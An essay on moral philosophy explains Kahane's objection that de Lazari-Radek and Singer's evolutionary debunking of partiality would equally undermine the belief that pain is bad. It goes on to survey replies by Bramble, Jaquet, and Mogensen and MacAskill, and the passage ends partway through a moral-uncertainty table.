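# Guy Kahane's "Evolution and Impartiality" and the dispute with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer

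## The argument from evolution for impartial ethics

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone it affects. In principle it gives no extra weight to one's own good or to that of family and friends. Philosophers call this extra weight partiality, and most people think it is often justified. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolutionary theory supports their side, because it discredits the belief in favouring oneself and one's kin but not the belief in impartial concern for everyone. Kahane replied in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that this argument defeats itself, because it would equally discredit the belief that suffering is bad.

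We need an exact statement of the argument to judge that reply. The argument combines Henry Sidgwick's Victorian account of moral knowledge with ideas from a much more recent debate about how Darwin's theory affects ethics.

### Sidgwick's self-evident principles

Sidgwick taught at Cambridge and was one of the most influential ethical philosophers of the Victorian era, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004). In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907; first published 1874), he held that moral reasoning has to start from intuitions, which are judgements that seem plainly true without inference. He thought that strong desires, habit and the opinions of one's neighbours can all be mistaken for insight, so he set four conditions for an apparently self-evident proposition. Its terms must be clear and precise, its self-evidence must survive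 careful reflection, it must be consistent with whatever else one takes to be self-evident, and people no more likely to be mistaken than oneself must not deny it.

Most everyday moral rules fail Sidgwick's tests for self-evidence. He imagined being stranded on a desert island with his family and finding an abandoned orphan there. He thought it was certainly not evident that he owed the orphan less than he owed his own children. Crisp (2025) finds this claim remarkable and suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject it. His article, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, has the same title as the paper it discusses.

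The principles that pass Sidgwick's conditions are much more abstract. A principle of justice rules out treating two people differently merely because they are two different people. A principle of prudence concerns the parts of a single life: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." We should therefore not prefer a smaller good now to a larger one later, allowing for uncertainty. The principle of benevolence requires a similar impartiality between people. Sidgwick derived it from two intuitions, that the good of any one individual matters no more from the point of view of the universe than the good of any other, and that a rational being ought to aim at good generally rather than at some part of it. Each person should therefore care about anyone else's good as much as his own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or bring about. De Lazari-Radek and Singer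 use "universal benevolence" to mean the core of this principle, that one individual's good matters no more, impartially considered, than anyone else's.

Prudence is compatible with universal benevolence, since someone can be neutral between today and next year and still care about everybody equally. Rational egoism, the much stronger view that each person has reason to promote only his or her own good, does conflict with universal benevolence. In his review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, the book de Lazari-Radek and Singer published in 2014, Schultz points out that neutrality about time does not entail egoism. Sidgwick nonetheless could not bring himself to reject egoism. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he did not see how anyone could prove to the egoist that it should not affect his ultimate aims.

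Egoism and universal benevolence often recommend the same conduct, but they conflict when, for example, the general good requires someone to risk his life for people he hardly knows. Sidgwick considered possible ways to reconcile them. Law, public opinion and conscience do not always make virtue serve a person's own interest. Sympathy is strongest towards family and friends, so it can lead people away from the general good as easily as towards it. A God who rewarded benevolence would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick had no clear intuition that such a being exists. He was left with two principles that seemed equally rational but could conflict, which he called the dualism of practical reason. In cases of conflict, he thought, reason would give no motive on either side and the stronger non-rational impulse would decide.

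Some philosophers find this too bleak. Roger Crisp and Derek Parfit pointed out that self-interest and the impartial good might each supply reasons that have weight without being decisive, so that a person could balance one against the other. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, reply that on this view someone could still act wrongly without going against any decisive reason, though they concede that some versions of it would do morality little damage. They hold that all reasons for action are impartial, and to defend this they need grounds for distrusting egoism that Sidgwick did not have.

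### How a belief's origin can discredit it

Sidgwick had asked whether the history of a belief can count against it. All beliefs have causes, he observed, so having causes cannot by itself be a defect. A critic has to show that the causes are "of a kind that tend to produce invalid beliefs". Present-day debunking arguments are attempts to show just that, and they share a simple form:

1. Some process explains why people hold a certain belief.
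2. The process is off-track: it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. So people are not justified in holding the belief, unless they have independent support for it.

Crisp gives the standard example, the belief that incest is wrong. That belief may have arisen because relationships between families, rather than within them, made societies more stable and lowered the risk of genetic disorders. If this is the whole explanation, people would feel that incest is wrong even in a case where no child could result and no family would suffer, whether or not it was wrong in that case, so the strength of the feeling is poor evidence that it is. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, notes that the 2014 book links its treatment of incest to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding, the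 tendency to go on condemning an act after running out of reasons.

None of this shows that incest is permissible. Someone who learns that her watch stopped yesterday should no longer rely on it, but it may happen to show the right time, and she can check another clock. Kahane insists on this point because, as he reads them, de Lazari-Radek and Singer sometimes write as if evolution could debunk moral principles themselves. A successful debunking explanation would remove the intuitive justification that Sidgwick thought belief in egoism had, but it would not show whether egoism is true.

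### Street's dilemma for realists

Philosophers can use debunking explanations selectively, against only some moral beliefs, or globally, against all of them. Street (2006) used them globally in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* to argue against evaluative realism, the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of anyone's attitudes.

Street begins with the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that they have reason to do what would help them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should treat well those who have treated them well. The opposite judgements are just as conceivable, but creatures inclined to make them would have left few descendants. Street thinks our ancestors inherited basic tendencies to experience one thing as calling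 for another, rather than finished moral judgements. A chimpanzee, for example, may feel drawn to help a companion that has groomed it. Reflective judgement came later and built on these tendencies. She grants that the evolutionary details are speculative, so she puts her argument in conditional form.

Realists then have to explain how selection relates to the independent truths they believe in. Street argues that if there is no relation, relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. We would reach the truth only by luck, and most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong. A realist may object that rational reflection corrects for this influence. Street replies that reflection about value always tests some value judgements against others, so if selection has distorted the judgements we start with, it has also distorted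 the ones we use to correct them.

Realists may answer instead that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival, which she calls the adaptive link account, is better. On this account, value judgements spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who judge that they should return favours do return them, and this helps them reproduce whether or not the judgement is true. The explanation needs no independent truths about value. It also doesn't have to explain how perceiving such truths would have helped anyone survive. Overlooking a moral fact doesn't endanger an animal in the way that failing to notice a fire can.

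Street concludes that we should give up realism, since she finds it far-fetched that most of our value judgements are mistaken. De Lazari-Radek and Singer want to keep realism and look for a moral belief that her premise about evolution does not apply to.

### The argument of 2012

Their complaint is that Street lumps together beliefs that differ greatly in how well evolution explains them. Sidgwick had made a similar move against Darwin, who suggested that if human beings had lived like bees, mothers would think they ought to kill their fertile daughters. As Crisp recounts it, the reply was that such speculation may cast doubt on particular rules of common-sense morality but does not touch the abstract utilitarian principle. The 2012 paper turns that reply into an argument, which chapter 7 of the 2014 book revises. In numbered steps it runs as follows:

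1. An intuition has the highest degree of reliability when it passes three tests: careful reflection leads to a conviction that it is self-evident; other careful thinkers independently agree; and there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of an evolutionary or other off-track process.
2. Natural selection favours attitudes that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes are correct.
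3. Giving priority to oneself and one's kin helps people survive and reproduce, so selection plausibly explains the belief in rational egoism and in other forms of partiality.
4. Those beliefs therefore fail the test of origin and lose their intuitive justification.
5. Impartial concern for strangers usually lowers a person's reproductive success, so selection would work against belief in universal benevolence, and no other off-track explanation of that belief is obvious.
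6. People can grasp universal benevolence because the capacity to reason evolved as a single package, which brought with it an ability to grasp moral truths.
7. Universal benevolence therefore passes all three tests.
8. Since universal benevolence keeps its justification and egoism does not, the dualism of practical reason is resolved in favour of impartiality.

The test of origin is new. Schultz reads the list as adding to Sidgwick's conditions without dropping any. The new test decides between egoism and universal benevolence, whereas Sidgwick's demand for consistency could show only that they cannot both be right as they stand.

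It is less clear how much failing that test proves. Kahane notices that the 2012 wording gives only a condition for counting an intuition as reliable, so failing the test removes one reason to trust an intuition without yet giving a reason to distrust it. Step 4 requires failure to be a reason for distrust, and Kahane thinks de Lazari-Radek and Singer plainly assume that it is. In the 2014 version, they say explicitly that an off-track explanation would "cast some doubt" on an intuition's reliability, though it would not show the intuition to be false.

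De Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism to show that universal benevolence passes the test of agreement. Crisp is unconvinced because the duties to help others in these traditions mostly depend on roles and reciprocity, so they are far from an impersonal principle about everyone's good. He adds that an egoist could equally point out that the same traditions treat some self-love as reasonable or even obligatory. He seems right that the agreement is looser than the argument needs. If so, the case for universal benevolence has to rest more heavily on its self-evidence and on the claims about evolution.

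Step 5 depends on assumptions about how our ancestors lived. According to Singer and de Lazari-Radek, they typically lived in groups of no more than 200 members. Evolution should have produced concern for oneself, kin, partners in cooperation and members of one's own group, but not for outsiders from whom nobody could expect anything in return. Crisp and others dispute whether this contrast separates egoism from impartiality.

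The package claim explains why anyone believes in universal benevolence if selection worked against it. Reasoning helped our ancestors solve problems that threatened their survival, but a creature able to reason may be unable to avoid discovering some truths of no practical use to it, as people have in advanced mathematics and physics. Perhaps selection could not keep the useful part of the capacity and discard the rest. The claim also gives realists a reply to Street's point about contaminated tools, because it treats moral insight as an application of a general ability to grasp truths a priori, that is, without relying on observation. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that Street never directly confronts this possibility.

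Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, argues that the package claim explains how we could have come to grasp moral truths but doesn't show that we do grasp them. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a useful capacity, that explains the belief without assuming it is true. The comparison with mathematics helps de Lazari-Radek and Singer up to a point, since advanced mathematics would also be a by-product and nobody distrusts it for that reason. But they themselves say that a capacity for mathematics would not have helped our ancestors unless it tracked the truth, and they agree with Street that holding only true moral principles brings no such advantage. Any reliability our moral reasoning has must then come from the reliability of our other reasoning, which is possible only if both use the same capacity.

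De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that the capacity to reason may not come as a package. Evolution tends to proceed piecemeal, and mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, so one would expect moral reasoning to be at least as distinct. In their 2014 book they say that evidence against the package would undermine the argument, and two years later they described their case as "persuasive but not decisive".

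Even with these reservations, the argument would help utilitarians considerably if it succeeded. The most common objection to their theory is that it conflicts with firm convictions, such as the conviction that a mother may put her own child before a stranger's. If evolution would have produced those convictions whether or not they were true, they no longer count as evidence against utilitarianism, while its central principle of impartiality remains credible. Singer had been arguing this way since at least 2005. Kahane and several other philosophers had warned that the strategy was risky because utilitarianism also builds on dispositions that evolution probably shaped, and Kahane reads the 2012 paper largely as a reply to that warning.

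The conclusion does not establish utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer allow that other completely impartial theories may survive the test of origin equally well. Universal benevolence also does not specify what anyone's good consists in, and Kahane's objection starts from this omission.

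## Kahane's objection that the argument also undermines the badness of pain

Kahane accepts for the sake of argument that selection explains belief in partiality but not belief in universal benevolence. He doubts both claims, but he wants an objection that does not depend on further speculation about our ancestors. He objects that if an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit the belief that a mother may put her own child first, it is also enough to discredit the belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarians cannot do without.

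In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a 2011 article in *Noûs*, Kahane criticised philosophers such as Singer who use evolutionary explanations to debunk only some evaluative beliefs. They share Street's assumption that evolution does not track truths about value, so they have to explain why her global argument fails. He warned that even someone who managed this would have to revise common beliefs about value far more radically than utilitarians expect. His 2014 reply develops this point against de Lazari-Radek and Singer.

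### Benevolence needs an account of well-being

Suppose a doctor has one dose of morphine and two patients, her brother and a stranger who is in worse pain. Under the principle of universal benevolence, she should not favour her brother merely because he is her brother. But the principle gives her a reason to treat the stranger only if pain relief is good for the person who gets it, which is a separate belief. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that without a theory of well-being their principle is "empty of content". So far they have defended only the conditional claim that if something is good for individuals, we should be impartial about who gets it.

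Kahane uses "well-being" to mean what is actually good for someone. A psychologist could describe what people enjoy and seek without claiming that any of it is good for them. Evolutionary explanations need not cast doubt on such descriptions, but the descriptions would not settle what the doctor should do.

Sidgwick claims that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Davies (2015) notes in an unpublished draft that this would also be true if nobody's good mattered at all from that point of view. Davies distinguishes this problem from Kahane's, which arises even if everyone's good does matter, because we may still have no justified belief about what anyone's good consists in.

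The belief that pain is bad looks easier to explain by evolution than any other belief about what is good or bad for people. Kahane quotes Street, who asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, and to think how few descendants it would leave. This explanation doesn't require an elaborate account of ancestral life or a theory of how reason evolved. The belief therefore fails the 2012 paper's test of origin, and Kahane reads de Lazari-Radek and Singer as conceding the point. Sidgwick apparently never considered the problem, even when he cited Herbert Spencer's evolutionary account of our concern with pleasure and pain.

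Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, observes that Street's passage is the only argument Kahane offers here, and that it is about liking or hating pain, not about believing that pain is bad. An animal that hates pain will avoid it without having any view about value. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, repeats an answer already given in the 2011 article, that if selection gave us an aversion to pain for reasons unconnected with its badness, and the aversion then gave rise to the belief, the belief still has an off-track source. That seems enough to sustain the objection, though it now depends on selection explaining why we hate pain, which Bramble also disputes.

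### What would be left of well-being

If debunking explanations apply to every belief about well-being, we have no reason to think that pleasure, love, knowledge or anything else makes anyone's life better or worse. Kahane calls this well-being scepticism. Sidgwick feared that the dualism of practical reason would reduce the "Cosmos of Duty" to chaos. Kahane writes that well-being scepticism would avoid this chaos only because the cosmos would be empty. Universal benevolence would still be justified, but it would recommend nothing.

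De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated this problem and answered it briefly. They said that if no theory of well-being were immune to debunking, we could not prefer one theory to the others for its immunity, but it would not follow that every theory is false. Hedonists and their opponents could then presumably keep using their other arguments.

Kahane thinks this misunderstands debunking. Debunking removes justification, so a theory that escapes it gains no support over its rivals. He imagines people who disagree about why their cult leader is so great, then discover that they admire him only because they were brainwashed. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great in any way, rather than resume the disagreement on equal terms. He may still be great, just as some theory of well-being may still be true, but that possibility gives them no reason to believe that he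 is. This reply seems decisive against the 2012 answer, since de Lazari-Radek and Singer take the same view of partiality and do not tell egoists to carry on with their earlier arguments.

Kahane also thinks de Lazari-Radek and Singer were too quick to treat all theories of well-being alike. They had objected to Street that evolution explains some moral beliefs much better than others, and the same is true of beliefs about well-being. Beliefs about pleasure and pain are the easiest to explain, and beliefs about the value of getting what we want probably come next. At the other extreme, it is hard to see why selection would have favoured the view that a good life consists of ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths, of celibate communion with God, or of a Nietzschean pursuit of beauty that might even revel in pain. Combining the contemplative view with universal benevolence would give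 a form of utilitarianism on which we should promote contemplation impartially and agony is not intrinsically bad.

Neither Sidgwick nor Singer could accept such a theory. But Kahane finds it odd to assume that removing all evolutionary influence from ethics would leave one of the theories philosophers already defended. He adds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer could plausibly reject the ascetic theory only because they are convinced that suffering must be bad, whatever any argument implies. Singer has criticised others throughout his career for relying on intuition in this way.

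Jaquet draws an even stronger conclusion, that on these principles the belief that pain is good would be better justified than the usual belief that it is bad. This goes too far, because lacking an evolutionary explanation is only one of the three tests. The belief that pain is good fails the other two, self-evidence and agreement, and the ascetic views do not do much better. Kahane says only that such views might survive "to fight another day", and he allows that they may have off-track causes of their own, such as social usefulness. Scepticism about well-being is therefore the likelier outcome, and it is damaging enough. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), who are also sympathetic to utilitarianism, take the threat seriously. They agree in *Evolution, utilitarianism, and normative uncertainty* that commonsense beliefs about well-being look like prime candidates for debunking.

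### Ways of saving the belief that pain is bad

A utilitarian might reply that defeating egoism is a major achievement and the question of well-being can be settled later. Kahane answers that the two issues are connected, because the obvious defences of the belief that pain is bad would also defend partiality.

One defence is to deny that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad. Kahane considers this hopeless, but he needs only the weaker claim that it is very unlikely that evolution explains partiality but not our view of pain. He also argues that the case against egoism rules out this defence. Believing that I should promote my own good does not affect what I do until I have some belief about what my good is. A creature that put itself first but thought that injury benefited it would not have lived long. So if selection favoured belief in self-interest, as the 2012 argument requires,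 it must have favoured it together with familiar beliefs about pain, pleasure and death. Kahane claims only that the abstract belief would have brought little or no advantage without these specific ones, not that evolution always works through specific beliefs.

This objection is one of Kahane's best arguments because it relies on a claim his opponents have to make anyway. It has a gap, since an aversion to pain could have guided a self-interested creature without any belief that pain is bad. But anyone who raises this point has to explain why partiality is different. A parent who loves her child will feed it before a stranger's, whether or not she has any belief about what parents owe their children.

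Another defence is that evolution pushed us to believe that pain is bad and, by a lucky coincidence, reason independently supports the same belief. Kahane thinks Derek Parfit defends the belief this way in *On What Matters* (2011). But many people would say that partiality also seems right on reflection. If utilitarians reply that this only reflects evolution's influence, not reason, partialists can say the same about the belief that pain is bad. Crisp agrees that anyone can appeal to self-evidence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer warn that a strong feeling that it is right to favour our own children does not make it right, and Crisp points out that the warning applies equally to universal benevolence.

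Careful reflection might support the belief that pain is bad but not the belief in partiality. Kahane replies that Sidgwick found egoism as rational as benevolence, and that if a priori argument could refute partiality, nobody would need to bring in evolution. His second point overlooks the possibility that reflection may weaken a belief without refuting it, and that information about the belief's origin could then be enough to reject it. Crisp describes something like this in his own thinking. He imagines choosing between two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better. He is more inclined to accept a debunking explanation of the thought that he has reason to favour himself than of the principle that, other things equal, there is reason to produce the most happiness. Perhaps, then, evolution can count against a doubtful belief without undermining a firm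 one. But the 2012 test of origin does not distinguish between doubtful and firm beliefs, and most parents will deny that their belief in partiality was doubtful to begin with.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer refer in a footnote to a different defence, which Knut Skarsaune published in 2011. In his reply to Street, Skarsaune first supposes that pain is bad. In that case, the belief that selection disposed us to hold, that pain is bad, is true, even though selection was not responding to pain's badness. If pain is not bad, our evaluative beliefs are systematically mistaken, but that would follow without any evolutionary argument, and realism allows for the possibility. Philosophers call this a third-factor reply because it uses an assumed truth about value to connect the evolutionary cause of a belief with the truth of that belief.

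Kahane points out that this does not yet support the belief that pain is bad, since it establishes only what follows if pain is bad and what follows if it isn't. To support the belief, we would have to rely on our deepest convictions while defending them, which can look like begging the question. Defenders of third-factor replies, such as David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg, answer that we also could not show perception or mathematics to be reliable without trusting some perceptual or mathematical beliefs.

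Kahane doesn't try to settle this, because a partialist can give the same reply. If parents do have stronger reasons to help their own children, then the belief that selection disposed them to hold is true. Defenders of third-factor replies also reject the principle that a belief is discredited whenever its cause doesn't track the truth, and without that principle the argument against partiality fails. A utilitarian could try to distinguish the two cases by allowing us to assume only what hardly anyone doubts, but outside moral philosophy hardly anyone doubts that parents may favour their children.

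The remaining option is to give up realism, as Street does to avoid moral scepticism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can block her argument if they have shown that we know at least one moral truth, the principle of universal benevolence. Kahane replies that Street's argument also works with the more specific premise that we know suffering is bad. If we know any evaluative claim with certainty, we know this one, so a view on which we do not know it is much less plausible.

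For antirealists of Street's kind, pain is bad because of our attitudes towards it, so evolution's influence on those attitudes does not undermine the belief that pain is bad. But our attitudes also favour ourselves and our families, so it does not undermine belief in partiality either. Hauskeller similarly argues that someone who wants to survive can rationally put his own good first even after he stops believing that he objectively ought to.

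Universal benevolence is harder to defend. It is logically compatible with antirealism, but if moral truth depends on human sentiments, it presumably depends partly on those that lead people to reject utilitarianism. Jaquet considers whether utilitarians could appeal instead to what an ideally informed observer would approve of. Such an observer would favour utilitarianism only if she were impartial, and then her attitudes would differ from our evolved ones, so the antirealist could no longer explain why evolved moral beliefs are true by saying that they describe our own attitudes.

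Kahane therefore offers two options. We can accept realism and universal benevolence but give up the badness of pain, or accept antirealism and the badness of pain but give up universal benevolence. He thinks many people would find the second far more attractive, perhaps including de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Singer once told him that he would lean towards some form of antirealism if he could not resist the evolutionary argument against realism. These are the only options only if all values are objective or none are, an assumption Jaquet rejects.

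### The dilemma and how far it extends

The objection as a whole runs as follows:

1. Evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains belief in partiality.
2. So if its origin deprives belief in partiality of its justification, the belief that pain is bad loses its justification too, unless some defence saves it.
3. Any defence that saves the belief that pain is bad also saves belief in partiality.
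4. Therefore either the evolutionary argument against partiality fails, or we are not justified in believing that pain is bad.

Kahane's objection shows only that utilitarians cannot use this argument to support utilitarianism, not that utilitarianism is false. The third premise is the most ambitious because it covers every possible defence. In footnotes, Kahane considers two more defences that would not obviously help a partialist, so he has to argue that they fail.

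One reply is that we know by introspection that pain is bad, because we can feel how bad it is. Critics have discredited many moral judgements by tracing them to emotional reactions, but Katz (2008) finds it hard to see how anyone could do the same with our apparent perception that our own suffering is bad. A parent does not seem to know by introspection, in the same way, that her child's good matters more than a stranger's.

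Kahane replies that introspection would be a very different source of knowledge from the general capacity to reason on which de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely. Appealing to it also assumes that pain is bad because of how it feels, which he finds plausible but which Sidgwick, on a common reading, rejected. More importantly, we may learn through introspection that we are in pain, and what the pain is like, without learning that it is bad. For an objectivist, the badness of pain is presumably a necessary truth that we know a priori, and it is unclear how introspection could reveal such a truth. Evolution would also have disposed us to judge that pain is bad whenever we feel it, so we cannot be confident that the judgement comes from introspection alone.

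These replies raise a real difficulty for objectivists, but they do not rule out the defence. Kahane's case is weakest here. If pain is bad because of how it feels, introspection acquaints us with what makes it bad, and nothing comparable seems true of partiality.

The other defence is that pain is bad for us by definition, as part of what "well-being" means. If so, there might be no independent fact for our evolved belief to get wrong. Kahane objects that we can understand someone who denies that pain is bad, and that a linguistic convention could not make pain horrid or stop it being horrid. He adds that it would be ad hoc for de Lazari-Radek and Singer to treat morality as a substantive matter but well-being as a matter of what words mean. He seems right about this, since philosophers who disagree about well-being don't appear to be misunderstanding the word.

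Kahane advises utilitarians to join the philosophers trying to block evolutionary debunking arguments and to defend their theory on other grounds. Otherwise, he warns, they risk "a kind of epistemic suicide". In a final note he says that anyone who uses such arguments to support a substantive moral view seems to face a similar dilemma. He does not argue for this separately. It is plausible for any theory that gives weight to suffering, as nearly all do, if its defenders assume that an off-track origin is enough to discredit a belief. Some criticisms of moral beliefs do not need that assumption. For example, someone who condemns incest only because of the risk to children has no reason to condemn a couple who cannot have children, however the belief evolved.

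## Attempts to keep both impartiality and the badness of pain

To escape Kahane's dilemma, a utilitarian has to find a way to treat our belief that pain is bad differently from our belief in partiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, Bramble, and Jaquet each argue that evolution does not discredit the belief about pain. Mogensen and MacAskill are willing to grant that it does, but argue that utilitarianism can still guide action.

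### Motivation without belief

In their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that selection favoured the belief that pain is bad. Pain feels bad enough to make us avoid it, whatever we believe about its value, so the belief brings no reproductive advantage. They contrast this with the belief that incest is wrong, which helps people who want sex with relatives to resist, especially when society reinforces the belief. Bramble adds that believing pain is bad might even do harm, by making a creature so intent on immediate relief that it neglects its kin or its own future.

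Jaquet doubts the contrast. Masochists seek some pains and ascetics turn down pleasures, so pain and pleasure do not always motivate people as the argument requires. Most people also find incest disgusting, which already gives them a strong motive to avoid it. If a strong aversion makes the matching belief superfluous, the belief that incest is wrong escapes debunking too, though the book gives it as an example of a discredited belief. Belief in egoism may also escape, since people look after themselves whatever they believe. The argument for resolving Sidgwick's dualism would then fail.

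Jaquet also objects that the belief that pain is bad could still be a by-product of an evolved aversion. De Lazari-Radek and Singer trust the belief in universal benevolence because they think it is a by-product of reason, but they have given no similar reason to trust a by-product of an aversion. They did not give one when they answered four other critics in 2016, and they did not mention Kahane there.

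### Whether hatred of pain came first

Bramble suggests that natural selection may not explain why we hate pain. Street imagines a creature that relishes the feeling of its bones breaking. It would die young because, for animals like us, pain accompanies injury. But perhaps injury did not hurt our earliest ancestors, although they already hated pain. If random mutations then made injury painful for some of them, those animals would have taken more care to avoid it and left more descendants. In that case, selection explains only why broken bones hurt.

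A realist can then say that animals hated pain because it was bad for them. Its badness might be so obvious that even a simple creature would notice it, or it might cause the hatred without being noticed. In a note, Bramble concedes that the original hatred might have some other explanation, involving neither usefulness nor badness, but does not pursue the possibility. It deserves more attention, because a hatred with such an origin would be just as off-track as one that evolved because it was useful.

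Bramble also considers a rival account in which the painfulness of injury and the hatred of pain evolved together. Animals face many kinds of damage, and a single hated feeling that accompanies all of them may be easier to evolve than a separate aversion to each. Bramble accepts that if this is what happened, the debunking explanation succeeds. He thinks it unlikely, because any feeling could then have been the hated one, whereas pain seems worth hating. Many things we don't want to happen are not aversive in anything like the way pain is.

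The rival account still looks better. A warning that an animal only mildly preferred to avoid would not interrupt eating, mating or flight, so selection could explain much of pain's urgency. Selection may not explain why pain feels the way it does, but that is a puzzle about consciousness in general, and appealing to value would not obviously solve it. The impression that pain merits hatred is also the judgement whose origin is in dispute, and Kahane had already warned that evolution would dispose us to form it whenever we are in pain. The rival account also does not require the first animals that felt pain to respond to facts about value. Bramble cites no biological evidence that hatred of pain came first.

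If Bramble is right, though, he has answered Kahane. It would be hard to argue in the same way that parents first loved their children because the children mattered more, and that selection made use of this later. But Bramble's answer requires a different theory of moral knowledge from de Lazari-Radek and Singer's. They say that we discover truths about value through a general capacity to reason, which emerged late. Bramble thinks that much simpler creatures responded to such truths, and that selection depended on their doing so.

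### Objective morality and subjective well-being

Jaquet accepts that evolution explains our attitude to pain and changes the theory of well-being instead. On his hybrid view, moral truths are objective, so torture would be wrong even if nobody disapproved of it. But what is good or bad for a person depends on that person's attitudes, and pain is bad for us because we dislike it.

If what is good for us depends on our attitudes, evolution could shape our beliefs about well-being without making them unreliable, because it would also shape the attitudes that make them true. For example, if selection had made us want pain, pain would have been good for us, and we would have correctly believed that it was. This defence does not apply to belief in partiality, because moral truths do not depend on our attitudes. Utilitarians need this asymmetry to reject partiality on evolutionary grounds while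 still holding that pain is bad.

The obvious theory of well-being to use is the desire theory, on which a person's good consists in getting what they want. Hedonism also fits if, as some philosophers think, taking pleasure in an experience means having a favourable attitude towards it, because well-being then depends on attitudes. If pleasure is instead one distinctive sensation, hedonism is an objective theory, on which pleasure is good for people whether or not they care for it.

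One worry is that this is just a convenient way of avoiding scepticism. Jaquet illustrates it with an analogy. Some psychologists think religious faith evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but nobody should infer that God's omniscience depends on our attitudes merely to save religious belief from debunking. Kahane had made a similar complaint about treating morality as a substantive matter and well-being as a matter of definition.

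Jaquet replies that there are independent reasons to treat judgments about what is good for someone differently from judgments about what is wrong. He quotes Peter Railton's remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that this good might fail to engage the person at all, even if they were rational and informed. We would have to know something about Charles Manson's mind to find out whether his life of killing was good for him, but not to judge that the killing was wrong. Many philosophers accepted a contrast of this kind long before anyone used it against Kahane, so the charge that it is ad hoc seems to fail.

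A harder objection is that the desire theory is itself objective. Knowledge may be good for you only because you want it, but the principle that getting what you want is good for you does not depend on anyone wanting it to be true. An evolutionary explanation might then debunk our belief in the principle. Jaquet admits that his answer is speculative, but he thinks selection probably did not produce this belief. Creatures that wanted their own desires frustrated would have done badly, but desires already motivate, so a further desire to satisfy them would usually be unnecessary. Sometimes it would even be a handicap, as when someone wants a best friend's partner. He thinks it more likely that people noticed that pleasure, health and other things they wanted were good for them, and reasoned from there to the general principle.

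Even if the speculation is correct, it does not meet the standard that Jaquet applied to the 2014 book, where he objected that a belief can be off-track without being an adaptation if it arises from attitudes that evolved for unrelated reasons. People who generalise from "pleasure is good" and "health is good" are starting from beliefs of this kind. Those beliefs are reliable if the desire theory is true, but we cannot assume that it is true when the question is whether we are justified in believing it. Jaquet also argues that the desire theory is as subjective as any theory could be, since even the view that right acts are those we approve of rests on a general principle that does not depend on our approval. That argument may settle how to classify the theory, but it does not show how we know that the theory is true.

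Jaquet's division also risks reviving egoism. He supports it by citing Kant's view that moral duties bind us whatever we want, while prudential duties depend on our desires. But if our desires create reasons to look after ourselves, an egoist can say that evolution shaped those reasons together with our belief in them, so the belief escapes debunking. To prevent this, Jaquet has to make only a person's good subjective and keep all reasons for promoting it objective. He also needs an objective principle that such subjective goods matter morally. Davies points out that something could be good for me because of my attitudes without being part of the good that everyone should promote. One can coherently say that it is part of that good, but universal benevolence then assumes more than equality between people.

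Preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy as many desires as possible, could accept all this without much regret. Singer used to be one, but according to Schultz, the 2014 book argues so forcefully against every desire theory that no satisfactory version seems to remain, and it defends hedonism instead. *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*, a collection of the book's chapter abstracts, describes this hedonism as partly internalist, meaning it partly accepts that a person's good must attract that person in some way.

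So Singer and de Lazari-Radek may still be able to adopt the hedonist version of Jaquet's proposal. In 2016 they were undecided about what pleasure is. If it is a particular kind of feeling, they have to explain why it would be good for someone who doesn't want it. If it is whatever mental state we want for its own sake, they avoid that problem but no longer have an account of pleasure that is independent of desire. They wrote that these problems needed more work. The second account would suit Jaquet's proposal, though it would make the value of pleasure depend on evolved desires.

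### Acting on a belief that may be debunked

Mogensen and MacAskill argue that a debunking argument should make us less confident that pain is bad, but should not reduce our confidence to zero, because then no future evidence could ever restore it. They also argue that no one should be certain that debunking arguments are sound. Utilitarians therefore still have to decide what to do while thinking that pain may be bad.

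Their answer uses a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. We score each option by how strongly each theory supports it. We then multiply each score by our confidence in that theory, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

They imagine that a villain will electrocute two people unless you electrocute one. Utilitarianism favours doing it. A rights-based theory, which they call deontology, forbids intentionally harming one person to save two others from the same harm. Suppose you are 70% confident in utilitarianism, 30% confident in deontology and only 30% confident that pain is bad. If these questions are independent, there are four possibilities:

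| | Deontology, pain bad | Utilitarianism, pain bad | Deontology, pain indifferent | Utilitarianism, pain indifferent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence | 9% | 21% | 21% | 49% |
| Electrocute one | 5 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Refuse | 25 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

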